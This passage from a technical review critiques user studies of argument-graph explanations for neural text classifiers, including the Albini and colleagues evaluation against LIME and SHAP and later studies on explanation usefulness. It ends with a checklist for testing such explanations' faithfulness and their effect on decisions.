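| A phrase, the filter's cloud and two words from the phrase | The word that fits the cloud | 85% | 50% |

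In the first and fourth tasks, an answer counted as correct if the filter was among the top 20% of supporters for the chosen topic. A filter can be a top supporter of more than one topic, so guessing might succeed more than a quarter of the time. In the third task, the researchers kept adding word clouds until participants had seen four supporters and four attackers, but the first pair was enough for most people.

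The first two tasks tested the word clouds. People could easily tell what a cloud was about, but they were much less sure which phrase would activate the filter. This is a weakness, because readers need to know which phrases activate the filter to predict how the network will respond to a new text.

The third task combined word clouds with support and attack, so its results don't show the effect of each. Users could guess "Business" from a cloud full of business phrases, with or without an attacker beside it. A version without the attacker would have shown whether the attack helped.

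The last two tasks tested whether the support relation agrees with human judgement. The fourth covered support from filters to topics, and the fifth covered the step from words to filters. People had to choose between a supporter and an attacker only in the fifth. No task required them to identify a filter that attacked the prediction, or to follow a word through a filter to the topic.

Agreement with human judgement is also different from faithfulness. If a classifier recognised business news by the name of a news agency, a faithful explanation would look wrong to most people. Albini and colleagues excluded uncertain predictions because an implausible explanation of one could result from either the classifier or the explanation method. This is sensible for a first test, but it leaves out many of the predictions that people most need explained.

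The printed margins of error, between 0.3 and 1 percentage points, are too small for 72 independent answers, which would give a margin of about 11 points at a success rate of 65.5%. Each participant must have answered many questions, and answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger than the printed margins. The main results are far enough above chance to hold even with wider margins.

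### Ratings against LIME and SHAP

Participants also rated explanations for ease of understanding, insight into the network and trust. Each participant saw a simple chart of class probabilities, a DAX, and an explanation from either LIME or SHAP. They answered "No", "Somewhat" or "Yes" for each quality.

| DAX compared with | Insight | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | higher (p < 0.004) | no significant difference (p = 0.32) |
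| SHAP | higher (p < 0.006) | higher (p < 0.002) |

Albini and colleagues also list ease of understanding among the advantages of DAXs, but they report no p-value for it. They suggest that the difference in trust between DAXs and LIME was not significant because few participants were experts. Their statistical test may be another reason, since it treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. A test that compared each person's own ratings would probably have been more sensitive.

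Higher ratings for insight are unsurprising, because only the DAX displays anything from inside the network. These ratings don't show that people understood the network better. More trust is an advantage only if people withhold it when the network is wrong, and the study didn't test whether they do.

Participants saw only trimmed explanations, with at most eight filters in each task. None saw a full graph like the one with 73 arguments, so the study didn't test whether people could read one.

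### Later studies

Later user studies have not filled the gap. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to rate explanations of diagnoses for ten patients who had lost consciousness. The explanations were sentences made from templates, and the model was a Bayesian network, not a neural network. One type of explanation gave the features that supported the diagnosis, another described how different features would lead to a different diagnosis, and a third ruled out alternative diagnoses.

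The physicians rated the first type highest, but most would not use any of the three to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were, and they disliked getting the same types of argument for every case. They often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations, yet they gave low ratings to the type that did the same. The way people argue therefore doesn't reliably predict which explanations they will like. The study can't show any effect on diagnosis, because the physicians made their diagnoses before they saw the explanations. There was also little room for improvement, since they all gave the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases.

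No published study appears to have measured whether an argument graph of a neural network helps people make better decisions or find errors. This needs testing because other kinds of explanation have not always helped. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often help no more than the prediction alone.

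Users' ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring how well it helps them perform a task. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of predictions about business processes. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the prediction, improved task performance but were rated lower for satisfaction and simplicity, so relying on ratings would have favoured a less useful explanation.

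*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) offers a promising design. It compares the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made, and measures people's learning as well as their accuracy. An argument graph could support a similar comparison by showing which filters favour each of the two classes. A suitable experiment would include some wrong predictions and give one group the graph, another a flat list of scores and a third only the prediction.

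### A checklist

Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attribution scores report a randomisation test, at least one measure of faithfulness, at least one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. For an argument graph, the following checks cover these points and a few more:

1. **Read the labels.** Find out whether "support" means raising the next unit or helping the class, and how the method calculates strengths.
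2. **Add up what is missing.** Ask for the total support and the total attack that the display leaves out.
3. **Switch arguments off.** Remove the strongest supporters and attackers in turn. Record the change in the class's score and probability, and state what replaced each activation.
4. **Randomise the weights.** The graph should change substantially, including its signs.
5. **Repeat the explanation.** Try slightly altered inputs, and new random starts if the method merges neurons. For merged networks, also ask for the structural unfaithfulness.
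6. **Include mistakes.** As *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) points out, a model's accuracy and an explanation's fidelity are independent, so test the explanation on wrong predictions too.
7. **Measure what people do.** Compare their decisions and the errors they catch with those of people who saw only the prediction, using the same trimmed display that real users will get.
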